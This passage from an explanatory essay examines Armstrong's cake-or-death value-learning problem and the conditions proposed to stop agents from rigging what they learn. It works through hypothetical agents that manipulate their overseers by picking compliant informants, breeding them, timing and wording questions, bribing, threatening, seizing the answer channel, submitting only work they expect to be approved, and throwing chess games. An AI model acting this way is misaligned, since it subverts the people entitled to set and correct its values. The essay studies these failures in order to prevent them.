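| One cake or nine deaths | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Stays silent |
| Four cakes or three deaths | 4 | 1 | 2 | Asks, and would pay up to 2 |

If the agent becomes three times as good at killing, its scores return to exactly those of the original problem. M(u) covers everything the agent expects to achieve after the answer, so an agent that merely expects to improve later will already prefer "death". To keep the answers balanced, the designer would have to forecast how much the agent could eventually achieve under each candidate, which is hardest for the most capable agents.

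The designer could instead adjust the scale as the agent's abilities change, so that the best outcome the agent can achieve always counts as 1. But the worth of a death relative to a cake would then depend on the size of the agent's oven. The agent would also have little reason to get better at anything, since baking one cake when it can bake only one would score the same as baking a hundred when it can bake a hundred.

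And somebody has to estimate the best outcome. If the estimate comes from the agent, it can claim that it could kill at most one person, which makes each death worth a full point, and then kill three. (Armstrong's own remedy adds a constant to the score when the values change, and leaves the scale alone.)

### An agent that writes its own answer

Steering is easiest when the agent consults no informant. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is trying to learn whether humans prefer cake or death and can question two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI could also ignore the guards, write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and treat what it wrote as the truth. Armstrong's 2015 paper mentions a more practical version, in which the agent takes over the channel that delivers its answers and feeds itself answers of its choosing.

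Writing a word takes almost no effort, so the agent scores nearly 3 without needing a programmer it can fool. It can also choose any candidate utility function on its list. If the designers had included a third one that gives a point for each pebble moved, and the agent could move a thousand pebbles, it would write "pebbles" even if it had initially given that candidate a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

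This need not look irregular to the agent. In the post's analogy, someone has flipped a coin and left it on a rock. You can visit the coin in an hour, and you have to predict which side will be showing an hour after that. The sensible method is to start at even odds and then go by what you last saw. But you are allowed to pick up the coin, and if you turn it to heads, your last observation will be heads and your prediction will be correct. Your starting odds and your rule for updating them are the same as those of someone who only looked.

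An agent can force its own answer only if it can still affect the thing it reads. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't change. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write that reward itself.

#### The resemblance to wireheading

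An agent is wireheading when it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the work that the signal is supposed to measure. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) argues that rigging is the form that value-learning agents are especially prone to. In both cases, the agent itself sets a quantity that its designers meant to give it information about the world.

A wireheading agent that has fixed its reward signal at the maximum has almost nothing left to achieve, like the chess AI that rewrote its own utility function. The cake-or-death agent that writes "death" has only chosen its goal, and it scores nothing until it has killed people. An agent that chooses its own goal could therefore easily be more dangerous to the people around it than one that wireheads.

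The 2018 post shows that a small change can make rigging possible. In its example, a bot manages a forum and earns a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter its secret sections, which it checks by asking for a password. If the bot can send only one fixed message, a request for the password, it can't affect whether a user knows it. Once the bot can send any message, its best plan is to tell every user the password and then let them all in.

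A reader replied that this is just a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. On this view, the designers' mistake was to reward the bot for admitting people who knew the password, when they wanted it to admit people they had authorised. That is a fair description of the mistake, but knowing the password was a good sign of authorisation until the bot could give people the password.

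## Whom, when and how the agent asks

If the agent can produce either one cake or three deaths, the answer "death" is worth 3 to it and "cake" is worth only 1. The agent doesn't have to lie or break anything to get "death". Anyone who asks a question has to choose whom to ask, when to ask and how to word it. In a footnote to his 2015 paper, Armstrong lists ways an agent with a good model of its informants could use these choices to manipulate the answers.

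### A hundred Harrys and one Gertrude

Armstrong's 2016 model has 100 Happy Harrys, who answer "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who answers "death". As before, the AI is evenly split between cake and death and finds death easier. It also runs the incubators for the next generation, and will create 1,000 people, in any mixture of Harrys and Gertrudes, before it asks its question. It can also refuse to ask anyone, or remove its own learning process.

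Armstrong wanted to give the AI a lot of control over the answer without any option standing out as the default. If there is only one programmer and the agent can predict the answer, a designer could fix the problem by making the agent adopt that answer whether or not it asks. A commenter under *Cake, or death!* proposed roughly this, but noted that several advisers would complicate it. The lack of a default also gets in the way of this repair. In the 2016 model, the AI could predict all 101 answers correctly and still have no rule for choosing between them.

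Armstrong says that death is easier but gives no payoffs, so the figures below are based on those in the original example, one cake or three deaths.

| What the AI does | Chance of hearing "death" | Worth to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks a Harry | 0 | 1 |
| Asks one of the 101 people at random | 1/101 | 1.02 |
| Asks nobody, or removes its learning process | No answer | 1.5 |
| Creates 1,000 Gertrudes, then asks someone at random | 1,001/1,101 | 2.82 |
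| Asks Gertrude | 1 | 3 |

If the AI can choose its informant, it asks Gertrude. The Harrys outnumber her a hundred to one, but that doesn't matter, and neither does the make-up of the next generation. Forcing the AI to create 1,000 more Harrys would change nothing as long as it could still find her. (A child who knows what each parent will say can choose a career in the same way, and some language models have learned to single out the users who are easiest to persuade.)

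Pollsters guard against this kind of selection by choosing people at random. If the AI had to choose at random from the existing population, it would expect a score of 1 × 100/101 + 3 × 1/101, or about 1.02. It would expect a higher score from not asking, so the designers would also have to require it to ask and stop it from removing its learning process.

Even that would not be enough, because the AI shapes the population before it draws from it. With 1,000 new Gertrudes, a random draw is worth (100 × 1 + 1,001 × 3)/1,101, or about 2.82. Even if only 275 of the 1,000 new people are Gertrudes, just over a quarter of the population will say "death", and a random draw is worth more than silence. The draw itself is fair, so an auditor who checked only the draw would find no fault.

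A majority vote gives the AI even more control than random sampling, which would still leave some risk of drawing a Harry. The AI needs 551 of the 1,101 votes and already has one, so it creates 550 Gertrudes and is then certain to score 3.

Incubators are an extreme case, but an agent could shape its group of informants in milder ways. It might recommend new members for an advisory panel, or make the work tedious for members who tend to say "cake".

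#### Five questions for a learning method

Armstrong ends the model with five questions to ask of any approach to moral learning:

- What does the AI do before it has asked anyone?
- How does its behaviour change as it learns which answers people are likely to give?
- Does it try to manipulate the way it learns?
- Does it want to learn in the first place?
- Is the design "subagent stable"?

The ordinary decision rule does badly on all of them. If the AI expects to ask a randomly drawn person, it first fills the incubators with Gertrudes. If it can ask Gertrude directly, it can start preparing to kill people straight away, because it already knows which values it will have.

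The agent becomes more selective about whom it asks as its predictions improve. If it knew nothing about the 101 people, it would consider both answers equally likely, and asking a stranger would be worth 2 points. Once it learns that nearly all of them say "cake", it stops asking strangers. It would then give up as much as 1.5 points to find out which of them is Gertrude, since that is the difference in value between asking no one and getting her answer. An observer might see this as a careful effort to get to know people before consulting them.

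The table also shows when the AI has a reason to manipulate its learning process, since it gains from learning only when its teacher will say "death". Removing the learning process is worth the same as not asking, as long as nobody volunteers an opinion. If someone like Harry is about to tell the AI "cake" unasked, waiting is worth only 1, while removing the learning process first is worth 1.5. An AI that cannot reach Gertrude in time will therefore remove it.

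A subagent is another AI that an agent builds to act on its behalf. A design is subagent stable if the agent has no reason to build a subagent without the restrictions that the designers put on the original. Armstrong credits Soares and colleagues with the worry that, under one of his own repairs, an agent might create subagents that lack the component for updating values.

*Guarded learning* shows how hard it can be to close this loophole. The post proposes penalising an agent for actions that predictably push its values in one direction. Such an agent wouldn't build an unrestricted subagent, because it could foresee that the subagent would push its values towards "death". But an agent evenly split between two candidate sets of values would build a subagent that picks one at random and forces it on the agent. This would incur no penalty, because even odds leave the agent's expected values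 unchanged.

With the cake-or-death payoffs, this subagent is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for staying undecided. An honest question with an unpredictable answer is also worth 2. The agent gains from having definite values, and it gains the same amount whether they come from a coin toss or a person.

### Waiting until the programmer is tired

An agent with only one possible informant can still choose its moment. Armstrong's footnote mentions asking when people are particularly tired or particularly alert.

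Suppose the programmer says "cake" with probability 0.9 when alert and 0.4 when tired. Asking is worth 3 − 2*q*, where *q* is the probability of "cake", which comes to 1.2 when the programmer is alert and 2.2 when tired. Staying silent is worth 1.5. The agent therefore waits until late at night, when the programmer is tired, to ask. It would give up as much as 0.7 points to ask then rather than stay silent, or to tire the programmer out if that did not happen by itself.

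A log of the agent's questions would be misleading even though every answer in it was genuine. If the programmer is alert half the time, questions asked at random moments would get the answer "cake" 65% of the time, while the agent's questions get it 40% of the time. Anyone who read the log without the timestamps would conclude that the programmer tends to prefer death to cake.

When the agent prefers to ask depends on which goal is easier. If it can make three cakes or cause one death, asking is worth 1 + 2*q*, which is 2.8 with an alert programmer and 1.8 with a tired one. In this case the agent waits until the programmer is rested, as a conscientious assistant would. A designer could not tell from the timing alone which motive the agent had.

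Some learning rules also let the agent decide when to stop asking. Suppose each new answer replaces the last one, and an always-alert programmer gives each answer independently. If the agent can ask only once, asking is worth 1.2, which is less than staying silent. If it can ask up to twice, it stops if the first answer is "death" and otherwise asks again, which is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.38. With up to three questions, asking is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.38, or about 1.54, which is more than staying silent. The agent would ask up to three times here only because it can stop as soon as it likes the answer, not because it is being more careful.

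Assuming that the answers are independent is optimistic, since most people who have just said "cake" will say it again. The agent could avoid this problem by waiting a few weeks between questions.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

The agent can also act before it asks. Suppose it has already killed three people and can no longer bake a cake. The answer can't change the outcome, but it still changes how the agent scores it. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will value only cake and the outcome will be worth 0. If the programmer says "death", the same outcome will be worth 3. Without an answer, it is worth 1.5.

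Asking is now worth 3 × (1 − *q*), so the agent asks only when "cake" is less likely than "death". It will report to Gertrude and avoid the Harrys. Its programmers would see an agent that regularly submits work for review and nearly always gets approval, because it doesn't submit work it expects them to condemn.

In the comments under *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a participant describes a human who tells an AI, in effect, that the word "good" or "bad" will determine both whether its last action was right and what its values will be. The participant asks whether the AI would then want to get the human to say "good". By the arithmetic above, it would, because it has finished its work and only the human's verdict can still affect its score.

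If acting first doesn't change the answer, the agent does better by asking first, because it can then bake a cake if the programmer says "cake". With the tired programmer, asking first is worth 2.2 and asking afterwards is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Acting first is better only if it lowers the probability of "cake" from 0.4 to below about 0.27. Killing three people would probably make most programmers more likely to say "cake". But people may be more forgiving of a smaller action that they can no longer undo, and some actions cause people to approve of them.

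A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example of an action that creates its own approval. An AI is deciding whether to give a man heroin or ask him first. Its designers have made sure that asking always earns more reward than acting without permission. If the AI gives him the drug, it will see his look of ecstasy and learn a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, he will say no, and it will learn a function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking.

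Both functions give asking 2 more points than acting, as the designers intended. But the AI compares the 5 points it would have after injecting him with the 1 point it would have after asking, so it injects him.

The commenter suggested that the AI should choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only after seeing the result. That would work in this case, because asking is the best action under any mixture of the two functions. Someone objected under the post that the estimate depends on the AI's own actions. Judging by present values also brings back the naive version of the problem.

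### The two guards

An agent can sometimes put off learning while appearing thorough. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI with two guards, one truthful and one a liar. The AI could put off learning in this way if its procedure were to work out carefully which guard is truthful, wait until no doubt is left, and then ask that guard and accept the answer.

The AI can exploit this procedure, even though it sounds responsible. Suppose the AI is almost certain that the guard in red is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds causing death much easier than baking cakes. As long as any doubt remains, the procedure doesn't change the AI's values. If the AI removes the doubt, it will have to ask the red guard and will end up baking one cake, worth 1.

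It could instead walk away and ask nothing more, keeping its interim values and scoring 1.5 for three deaths. If it is powerful enough, it could take control of the red guard, force the answer "death" and score 3. It can take its time, because it doesn't have to update anything until it is fully certain.

A lower threshold would not help. If the AI had to act once it was 95% sure, it could stop investigating at 94%. Evidence has no effect on the AI's values below the threshold, and the AI can choose never to reach it. According to the post, an agent that mixes exact updating of probabilities with approximate methods may also be exploitable.

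#### Why asking a guard at random is learning

In another procedure, the AI immediately picks one of the guards at random, asks about cake and death, and takes the answer as the truth. This is safer from manipulation than the careful procedure, even though the AI will ask the liar half the time. *Learning and manipulating learning* counts it as a proper learning process and the careful procedure as an improper one.

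Before the question there are four possibilities, because the guard may be truthful or a liar and humans may prefer cake or death. If the guard says "cake", only two remain:

- The guard is truthful and humans prefer cake.
- The guard is a liar and humans prefer death.

The guard's answer rules out half the possibilities, and the AI could neither foresee nor change that answer. Asking is worth 2 and staying silent is worth 1.5, so the AI has an ordinary reason to ask.

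The AI still hasn't learned what its designers wanted to know. A random guard is equally likely to answer "cake" whichever option humans prefer, so the answer alone is no evidence of human preferences, and the AI will pursue the wrong goal half the time. The post nonetheless counts this as learning because it separates the question of whether the AI's values depend on anything outside its control from the question of whether they depend on the right thing. Observable facts alone do not establish what people prefer, so designers have to supply a rule that connects the two. "Do what the first guard says" is a poor rule of this kind, while "write a word on the ground and obey it" does not connect the AI's values to any independent fact.

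The procedure works only if the AI can't tell the guards apart when it chooses. Otherwise it could pick the guard who will say "death", as it would pick Gertrude. Randomness also doesn't help if the AI imposes it on the informant. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a discussion of machines that infer people's goals while helping them, mentions an AI that forces a human to answer a question at random. Like the coin-tossing subagent, this AI doesn't favour either answer, but the answer it gets no longer depends on what the human thinks.

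### How the agent words the question

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes a student, Sandra, who gets a later project deadline by how she words a single question. She expects that if she asks her teacher, Trisha, when the project is due, Trisha will say later this week. So she asks whether it is due "next week, or the week after", and Trisha says next week.

The question leaves out the answer that Sandra doesn't want. Trisha could still reject both options, but choosing one is easier. Her reply also isn't a mistake in the usual sense, because a teacher sets the deadline by announcing it. A leading question about the date of a public holiday might have got Sandra a wrong answer, but it wouldn't have changed the date. A programmer whose word determines an agent's values is in Trisha's position.

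Shah also describes a form of steering that would be harder to notice. Sandra could get Trisha to set early deadlines for the easy projects and late ones for the hard projects, which is the arrangement that suits Sandra best. If half the deadlines were going to be early anyway, half still would be, so somebody who only counted early and late deadlines would see nothing unusual.

#### Ambiguous questions

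An agent can use ambiguous language on purpose. Armstrong notes that it can also exploit cases in which it and its informant use a term slightly differently. Suppose the cake-or-death agent asks, "Should I make sure that nobody in this room is hungry tonight?" The programmer thinks of cake and says yes. But killing the three people in the room would also ensure that nobody there is hungry, so if the learning rule goes by the agent's understanding of the words, the agent has permission to kill them.

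The programmer has answered sincerely and the agent has recorded the answer accurately. To catch the problem, someone would have to ask how else the sentence could be interpreted by an agent that finds killing people easier than baking cakes. Explaining every term beforehand would help, but the agent has a reason to look for any term the designers forgot to explain.

#### Examples chosen for the lesson they teach

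Agents that learn values often have to generalise from a few cases, so they can also steer what they learn by choosing the cases. Armstrong's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the train onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop the train only by pushing somebody in front of it. Both versions exchange one life for several, but many people who would pull the lever would refuse to push.

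An agent that finds killing easy could ask people about trolley problems with levers, sidings and switches, collect their approvals, and generalise that killing is right whenever it saves more lives than it takes. An agent that would find a strict ban on killing easier could ask only about trolley problems that involve pushing someone to their death. Both would be reporting real human judgements. More data of the same kind would make each agent more confident in its conclusion without making its choice of questions any fairer.

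Asking both versions would reveal the conflict, and a designer could require this for the trolley problem because it is famous. For most moral questions, nobody has listed the framings that would change people's answers. An agent that models its informants well could identify these framings better than its designers can.

#### Questions without a settled answer

Some questions may have no neutral wording that we could require the agent to use. *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* says that moral concerns come and go. Few people today care whether Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus of France failed in their feudal duties to each other, and few of their contemporaries worried about reforming the law on medical negligence. When new questions arise, people will form positions on them partly because of circumstances that could have been different. According to the post,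 a sufficiently powerful agent could manipulate people's values by manipulating those circumstances.

If that is right, the wording of a question about something new can help to create the opinion it is supposed to measure. This objection is weaker for cake and death, where nearly everyone already has a firm view, than for the unfamiliar choices that a capable machine might bring about. Its designers would most need to rely on asking people about those unfamiliar choices.

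#### The order of the evidence

After the answers come in, the agent may still be able to influence the result by choosing the order in which it processes them. *Proper value learning through indifference* gives this as an example of a subtle change to an AI's own updating process.

If an agent applies the rules of probability exactly, the order in which it reads the answers doesn't affect the final result, but with simpler learning rules the order often matters. For example, if the first answer decides the result and the agent has 101 unread messages, 100 from Harrys and one from Gertrude, it will open Gertrude's first.

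Order can matter even if every answer counts. Suppose each answer moves the agent's probability for its candidate halfway to certainty, starting from an even split, and the agent has one "cake" and one "death" to process:

- If it reads "cake" first, its probability for cake rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. Three deaths are then worth 3 × 0.625 = 1.875.
- If it reads "death" first, the probability falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. Three deaths are then worth 3 × 0.375 = 1.125.

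The agent kills three people in both cases, but it scores 0.75 more by leaving "death" until last. It does this without speaking to anyone or altering any message. *Proper value learning through indifference* expects this kind of steering to be hard to detect, because a smart AI may understand much better than its programmers how its values will update. A programmer could fix the order in advance, for example by the time each message arrived, but the agent would then have a reason to influence when people write to it.

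### Bribery, threats and the channel itself

In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with is wrong. Most people would say no, and most would also say that brainwashing is wrong. He then asks what happens if the conversation and the brainwashing are the same thing. At present, nobody can overwhelm most other people in ten minutes of talk, so laws and customs can treat persuasion and coercion separately. A machine with that ability could overwhelm people without breaking any rule against force.

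The decision rule doesn't separate them either, because it compares only the chance that a method will produce the answer "death" with what the agent gives up to use it. Armstrong's list of manipulative questions therefore continues with bribing or threatening an informant and ends with taking over the communication channel, all from the same motive.

*Proper value learning through indifference* sorts these methods by how powerful the AI is. A weaker AI would rely on leading questions and social manipulation. A very powerful one could threaten people, or replace them with constructs that fit its programmed definition of a human and say whatever it wants. Designers might specify that values may change only in conversation with two named programmers, but according to the post, they would probably get such criteria slightly wrong and the AI would exploit the error.

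Some invented figures show how the agent's choice of method could change as it becomes more capable. Suppose the programmer will say "cake" unless a method works, and that each method carries a utility penalty that is the same under both candidates. A method that produces "death" with probability *r* is then worth 1 + 2*r* minus its penalty.

| Method | Chance of "death" | Cost | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
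| Silence | No answer | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leading question | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Threat | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Bribe | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Taking over the channel, for a weak agent | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Taking over the channel, for a strong agent | 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The weak agent offers a bribe and leaves the channel alone, because seizing it would be worth less to the agent than staying silent. If its designers tested it at this stage, they might conclude that it respects the channel. Once the agent is strong enough to take over the channel easily, it does so, even though its values and decision rule haven't changed.

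Writing a rule against each method would not solve the problem. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* explains why even a rule against the agent setting its own values directly would not be enough. If a human's "yes" or "no" determines the values and the agent can trick or coerce the human, the agent is still setting them indirectly. In the table, a strong agent that could no longer touch the channel would turn to bribery, then to threats if bribery were prevented, and would go back to leading questions if threats were prevented too. Leading questions are still worth 0.3 more than silence, and no simple rule can distinguish them from ordinary ones.

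## A condition that rules out steering, and the mixed statements it misses

Armstrong looked for a condition on the learning rule that would remove the agent's reason to steer, because banning methods of steering one by one would not work. He modeled the condition on a limit that probability theory places on how people can expect their own beliefs to change.

### Conservation of expected evidence

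Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has an infection. She orders a test that comes back positive for 90% of people who have the infection and 20% of people who don't. She can work out in advance where each result would leave her:

- The test will be positive with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Her probability of an infection will then rise to 0.09/0.27, or about 33%.
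- The test will be negative with probability 0.73. Her probability will then fall to 0.01/0.73, or about 1.4%.

If she weights these two figures by how likely each result is, she gets 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, her starting probability. A more accurate test would move her estimate further up or down, but the average would still be 10%.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave this principle its name. The proof takes one line. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation that will turn out to be either *o* or not *o*, the expected later probability of *h* is

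P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not o) = P(h)

The proof assumes only that the person is Bayesian, meaning that after seeing *o*, they will give *h* the probability they now give it conditional on *o*.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the principle comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took either fear or calm in a prisoner as proof of guilt. If either observation was going to make the judges more confident of her guilt, they should have been more confident before they looked at her.

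*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) points out that people sometimes misstate the principle as "you can't predict which way your beliefs will change". The doctor can predict that her probability will fall, and she will be right 73% of the time. She can't expect it to fall on average, because a rise, though less likely, would be larger. Armstrong's definitions refer to the "direction of change" in an agent's values, but his formulas also use the average.

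### The same condition for values

Armstrong's conservation condition applies the principle to the agent's candidate values. For every action *a* and every candidate *u*,

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))

The right-hand side is the probability the agent now gives to *u* being correct, and the left-hand side is the probability it expects to give to *u* after taking action *a*. Armstrong compares the condition to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. The principle is roughly that if you know what your future probability estimates will be, you should have those estimates now. Likewise, a value-learning agent that knows what its future values will be should have those values now.

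The condition still lets the agent learn. If both answers are equally likely, asking will move its probability for cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average of those two outcomes is still 0.5.

Now suppose the agent knows that the programmer would say "cake". After asking, it would give cake a probability of 1, so the condition requires it to give cake a probability of 1 already. Three deaths are then worth nothing to it, so if it stays silent, it bakes one cake, which is worth 1. Asking is also worth 1, so the agent no longer gains by staying silent. Without the condition, it refused to ask because silence was worth 1.5.

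The condition also helps when the agent is unsure what the programmer will answer. If the programmer will say "cake" with probability *q*, the agent must already give cake a probability of *q*.

| Probability that the answer is "cake" | Value of asking | Value of silence without the condition | Value of silence with the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
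| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Without the condition, the agent stopped asking once *q* passed 0.75. The condition ensures that asking is never worth less than not asking. The gain from asking is largest when *q* is 0.75, where the agent is least sure what to make.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a general proof that seeing free evidence before making a decision never lowers its expected utility, because the person can choose the best action for each result instead of one action for all of them. The proof assumes that the evidence doesn't change what the person values, so it doesn't apply to the original cake-or-death agent, whose values changed with the evidence.

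The condition also stops the agent from giving up points to hear an answer it already knows. Without the condition, an agent that could make three cakes or one death, and expected to hear "cake", would give up as much as 1.5 points to ask. With it, the agent already values the three cakes at 3, so it has nothing to gain by asking.

Designers can use the condition to test a learning rule before they build the agent. The rule "Believe whoever you ask" fails the test when the agent can choose between Happy Harry and Gory Gertrude. Asking Harry would move the agent's probability for cake to 1 and asking Gertrude would move it to 0, so its present probability can't equal both.

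### Why the condition has to be added

The cake-or-death agent is Bayesian, so some readers of Armstrong's 2014 posts didn't see how it could break a law of probability. He answered them in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, using the example of a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child gets its morality mainly from its parents and strongly suspects they would forbid the theft, so it takes the cookie without asking.

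Armstrong gives the child a utility of 0 for leaving the cookie, 1 for stealing it without having heard that stealing it is wrong, and −1 for stealing it after hearing that it is wrong. These preferences are legitimate, and given them, the child behaves rationally and breaks no law of probability.

Conservation of expected evidence covers only facts that don't depend on one's own decisions. Armstrong can't expect any plan of his to change his estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year. But he can easily change the probability of what he will do in the next ten seconds, because he decides that. The child treats the wrongness of stealing the same way, as something it settles by asking or not asking. The conservation condition requires the agent to treat its values like the number of pulsars, as facts its decisions don't affect. Designers have to add this requirement because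 the mathematics of belief doesn't provide it.

One reader objected that the child is really responding to penalties, since parents punish a theft more severely if they have just forbidden it. Armstrong agreed that the example was imperfect. The cake-or-death thought experiment doesn't have this flaw, since nobody punishes the agent.

### Statements that mix a fact with a value

The condition rules out steering through plain statements about values, such as "cake is right". Plain statements of fact aren't a problem either, because the agent is Bayesian. But Armstrong found that the agent can still have an incentive to avoid statements that combine facts and values.

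In his 2015 example, the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and someone will tell it which is the easy one, the one it can make three of, before it has to choose. As before, it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right, and it sees no connection between which is easy and which is right. It therefore plans to make three of whichever is easy, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

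Then a reliable source tells the agent that the right option is the hard one. Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will know that option is right and make one of it, which is worth 1 point. If the agent can see this statement coming, it will give up anything less than half a point to avoid hearing it. If it expected to hear that the right option is the easy one, it would score 3 points and would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear that.

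The statement leaves the agent's probabilities for cake and death where they were.

| Which option is easy | Which option is right | Probability before the statement | Probability after the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | Cake | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cake | Death | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Death | Cake | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Death | Death | 0.25 | 0 |

Cake is right in the first and third rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.5 both before and after the statement. Cake and death are symmetric in the example, so no action in it can shift probability from one to the other. The conservation condition therefore holds, but the agent still has a reason to avoid the speaker.

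In the mixed case, refusing to listen helps the agent by its own scoring. If it doesn't hear the statement, it still gives the easy option an even chance of being right, so it scores three of them at 1.5. Refusing to listen to ordinary bad news doesn't help. Suppose the agent values only cake and hears that its oven can bake one cake instead of three. Its expected score falls, but refusing to listen would not repair the oven.

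Armstrong's 2014 version has the same structure with different numbers. The AI gets one attempt to make one cake or one death. One of these tasks is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds a tenth of the time. If the AI knows nothing more, it picks a task at random, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. If it overhears that the right task is the hard one, its expected utility can't exceed 0.1, whatever else it learns, so it would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker than heard this.

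Such statements are common. Parents and teachers often tell children that the right thing to do is rarely the easy thing, and an agent that learned its values from people would probably encounter this advice early.

### Making the condition hold given any fact

The mixed statement doesn't change how likely the agent thinks it is that death is right. It changes how likely the agent thinks this is if death is easy. Before the statement that probability is 0.5, and afterwards it is 0. Armstrong therefore widened his definition of the sophisticated problem. Under definition 3.3, the problem can happen when

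u_s(a | h) − E(u_t(a | h)) ≠ 0

for some action *a* and some fact *h*. As before, u_s is the agent's utility function now and u_t is the one it will have later. In the example, let *a* be killing three people. Without supposing any fact, the agent values this at 1.5 now and expects to value it at 1.5 later, so the earlier definition finds no fault. Given that death is easy, the agent values it at 1.5 now but will value it at 0 after hearing the statement.

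The stronger conservation condition changes in the same way. For every candidate *u*, every action *a* and any fact *h*,

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

If *h* is something trivially true, such as "it will either rain or not rain", this reduces to the original condition.

The stronger condition repairs the example. Let *h* be "death is easy". The agent knows that if it listens, it will give death a probability of 0 given *h*. The condition requires it to give death the same probability given *h* if it doesn't listen. When it then finds out that death is easy, it will conclude that cake is right and bake one cake. If it finds out that cake is easy, it will kill one person. Either way it takes the hard option, which is worth 1 whether or not it has heard the statement, so it has no reason left to avoid the speaker.

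According to Armstrong, an agent that follows the decision rule and meets the stronger condition won't avoid learning values, facts or mixed statements, provided that learning uses no resources. It will also seek information about its values only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it would be indifferent to any change in its values.

Designers might want an agent that is more eager to learn than this, at least at first. Armstrong notes that adding such a motive would upset the balance. An agent that liked being sure of its values might avoid a person who was likely to contradict what earlier people had told it. He thinks designers who started from the two equations could at least calculate the size of this effect.

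#### Armstrong's doubts

In the 2014 post, Armstrong said he felt that a condition covering mixed statements would be enough to make value learning work properly. He added that he had felt the same about the original condition, so his intuition was probably unreliable.

By 2015 his main worry was that he didn't know how to build an agent that met the stronger condition. One idea was to assign initial probabilities to the candidate values and to factual statements, then adjust them until the equalities held. He couldn't say whether this would work in general, or whether a few extreme values would spoil it. He also suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful, and designers might have to limit which facts *h* could be.

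### Steering while the odds stay even

The original condition also fails to rule out some much cruder behaviour. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, lists five things an AI could do when its values depend on people's answers to questions:

- not ask
- ask casually
- ask emphatically
- build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other
- build a robot that works out what people are going to answer and rewires them to say the opposite

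If the AI thinks both answers equally likely, it will still think so whichever of these it chooses. (Under the post, Ryan Carey pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already named roughly the same condition "Weak Desire Reflection".)

An AI can gain by reversing an answer it can't predict if the honest answer tends to be the inconvenient one. Suppose one of the two options is hard to make, with even odds on which, and the programmer will name the hard one. An AI that asks honestly makes one of the hard option and scores 1. An AI that first reverses the programmer's answer hears the easy option named, makes three of it and scores 3.

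Armstrong and colleagues give a version of this that involves no violence. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip will decide its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and earns a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing the sides. If it does and the coin lands heads, it plays white but earns the reward only if white doesn't win.

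The agent has an even chance of ending up with the reward for a white win whether it swaps or not, so the original condition holds. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent would win 60% of its games by trying, its expected reward is 0.6 without the swap. With the swap, it can resign every game and expect a reward of 1, so it swaps and always loses on purpose.

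The stronger condition would rule this out. Let *h* be "the coin will land heads". Given *h*, the probability that the agent will want a white win is 1 if it leaves the rewards alone and 0 if it swaps them. The condition requires these probabilities to be equal.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong later gave these faults separate names. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* matches "rigging" to the sophisticated cake-or-death problem and "influence" to the 2014 version with mixed statements. An agent rigs its learning process when it pushes the expected result towards one candidate, for example by asking Gertrude. It influences the process without rigging it when it changes what it will learn but leaves the expected result alone, as the chess agent does. (Some of Armstrong's posts call a riggable process "biased".)

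*Uninfluenceable learning agents* attributes this subtler kind of interference to slow or incomplete learning. An agent that would have to wait for a person to confirm its goal may prefer to choose the goal at random, for the same reason an undecided agent would build the coin-tossing subagent.

Being uninfluenceable is a stricter requirement than being unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues write it in terms of reward functions. For every reward function *R* and every complete history of what the agent did and saw,

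P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Here μ is an environment, a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, including what each informant would say. The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct. The agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in, so the agent learns about values by learning facts about its environment.

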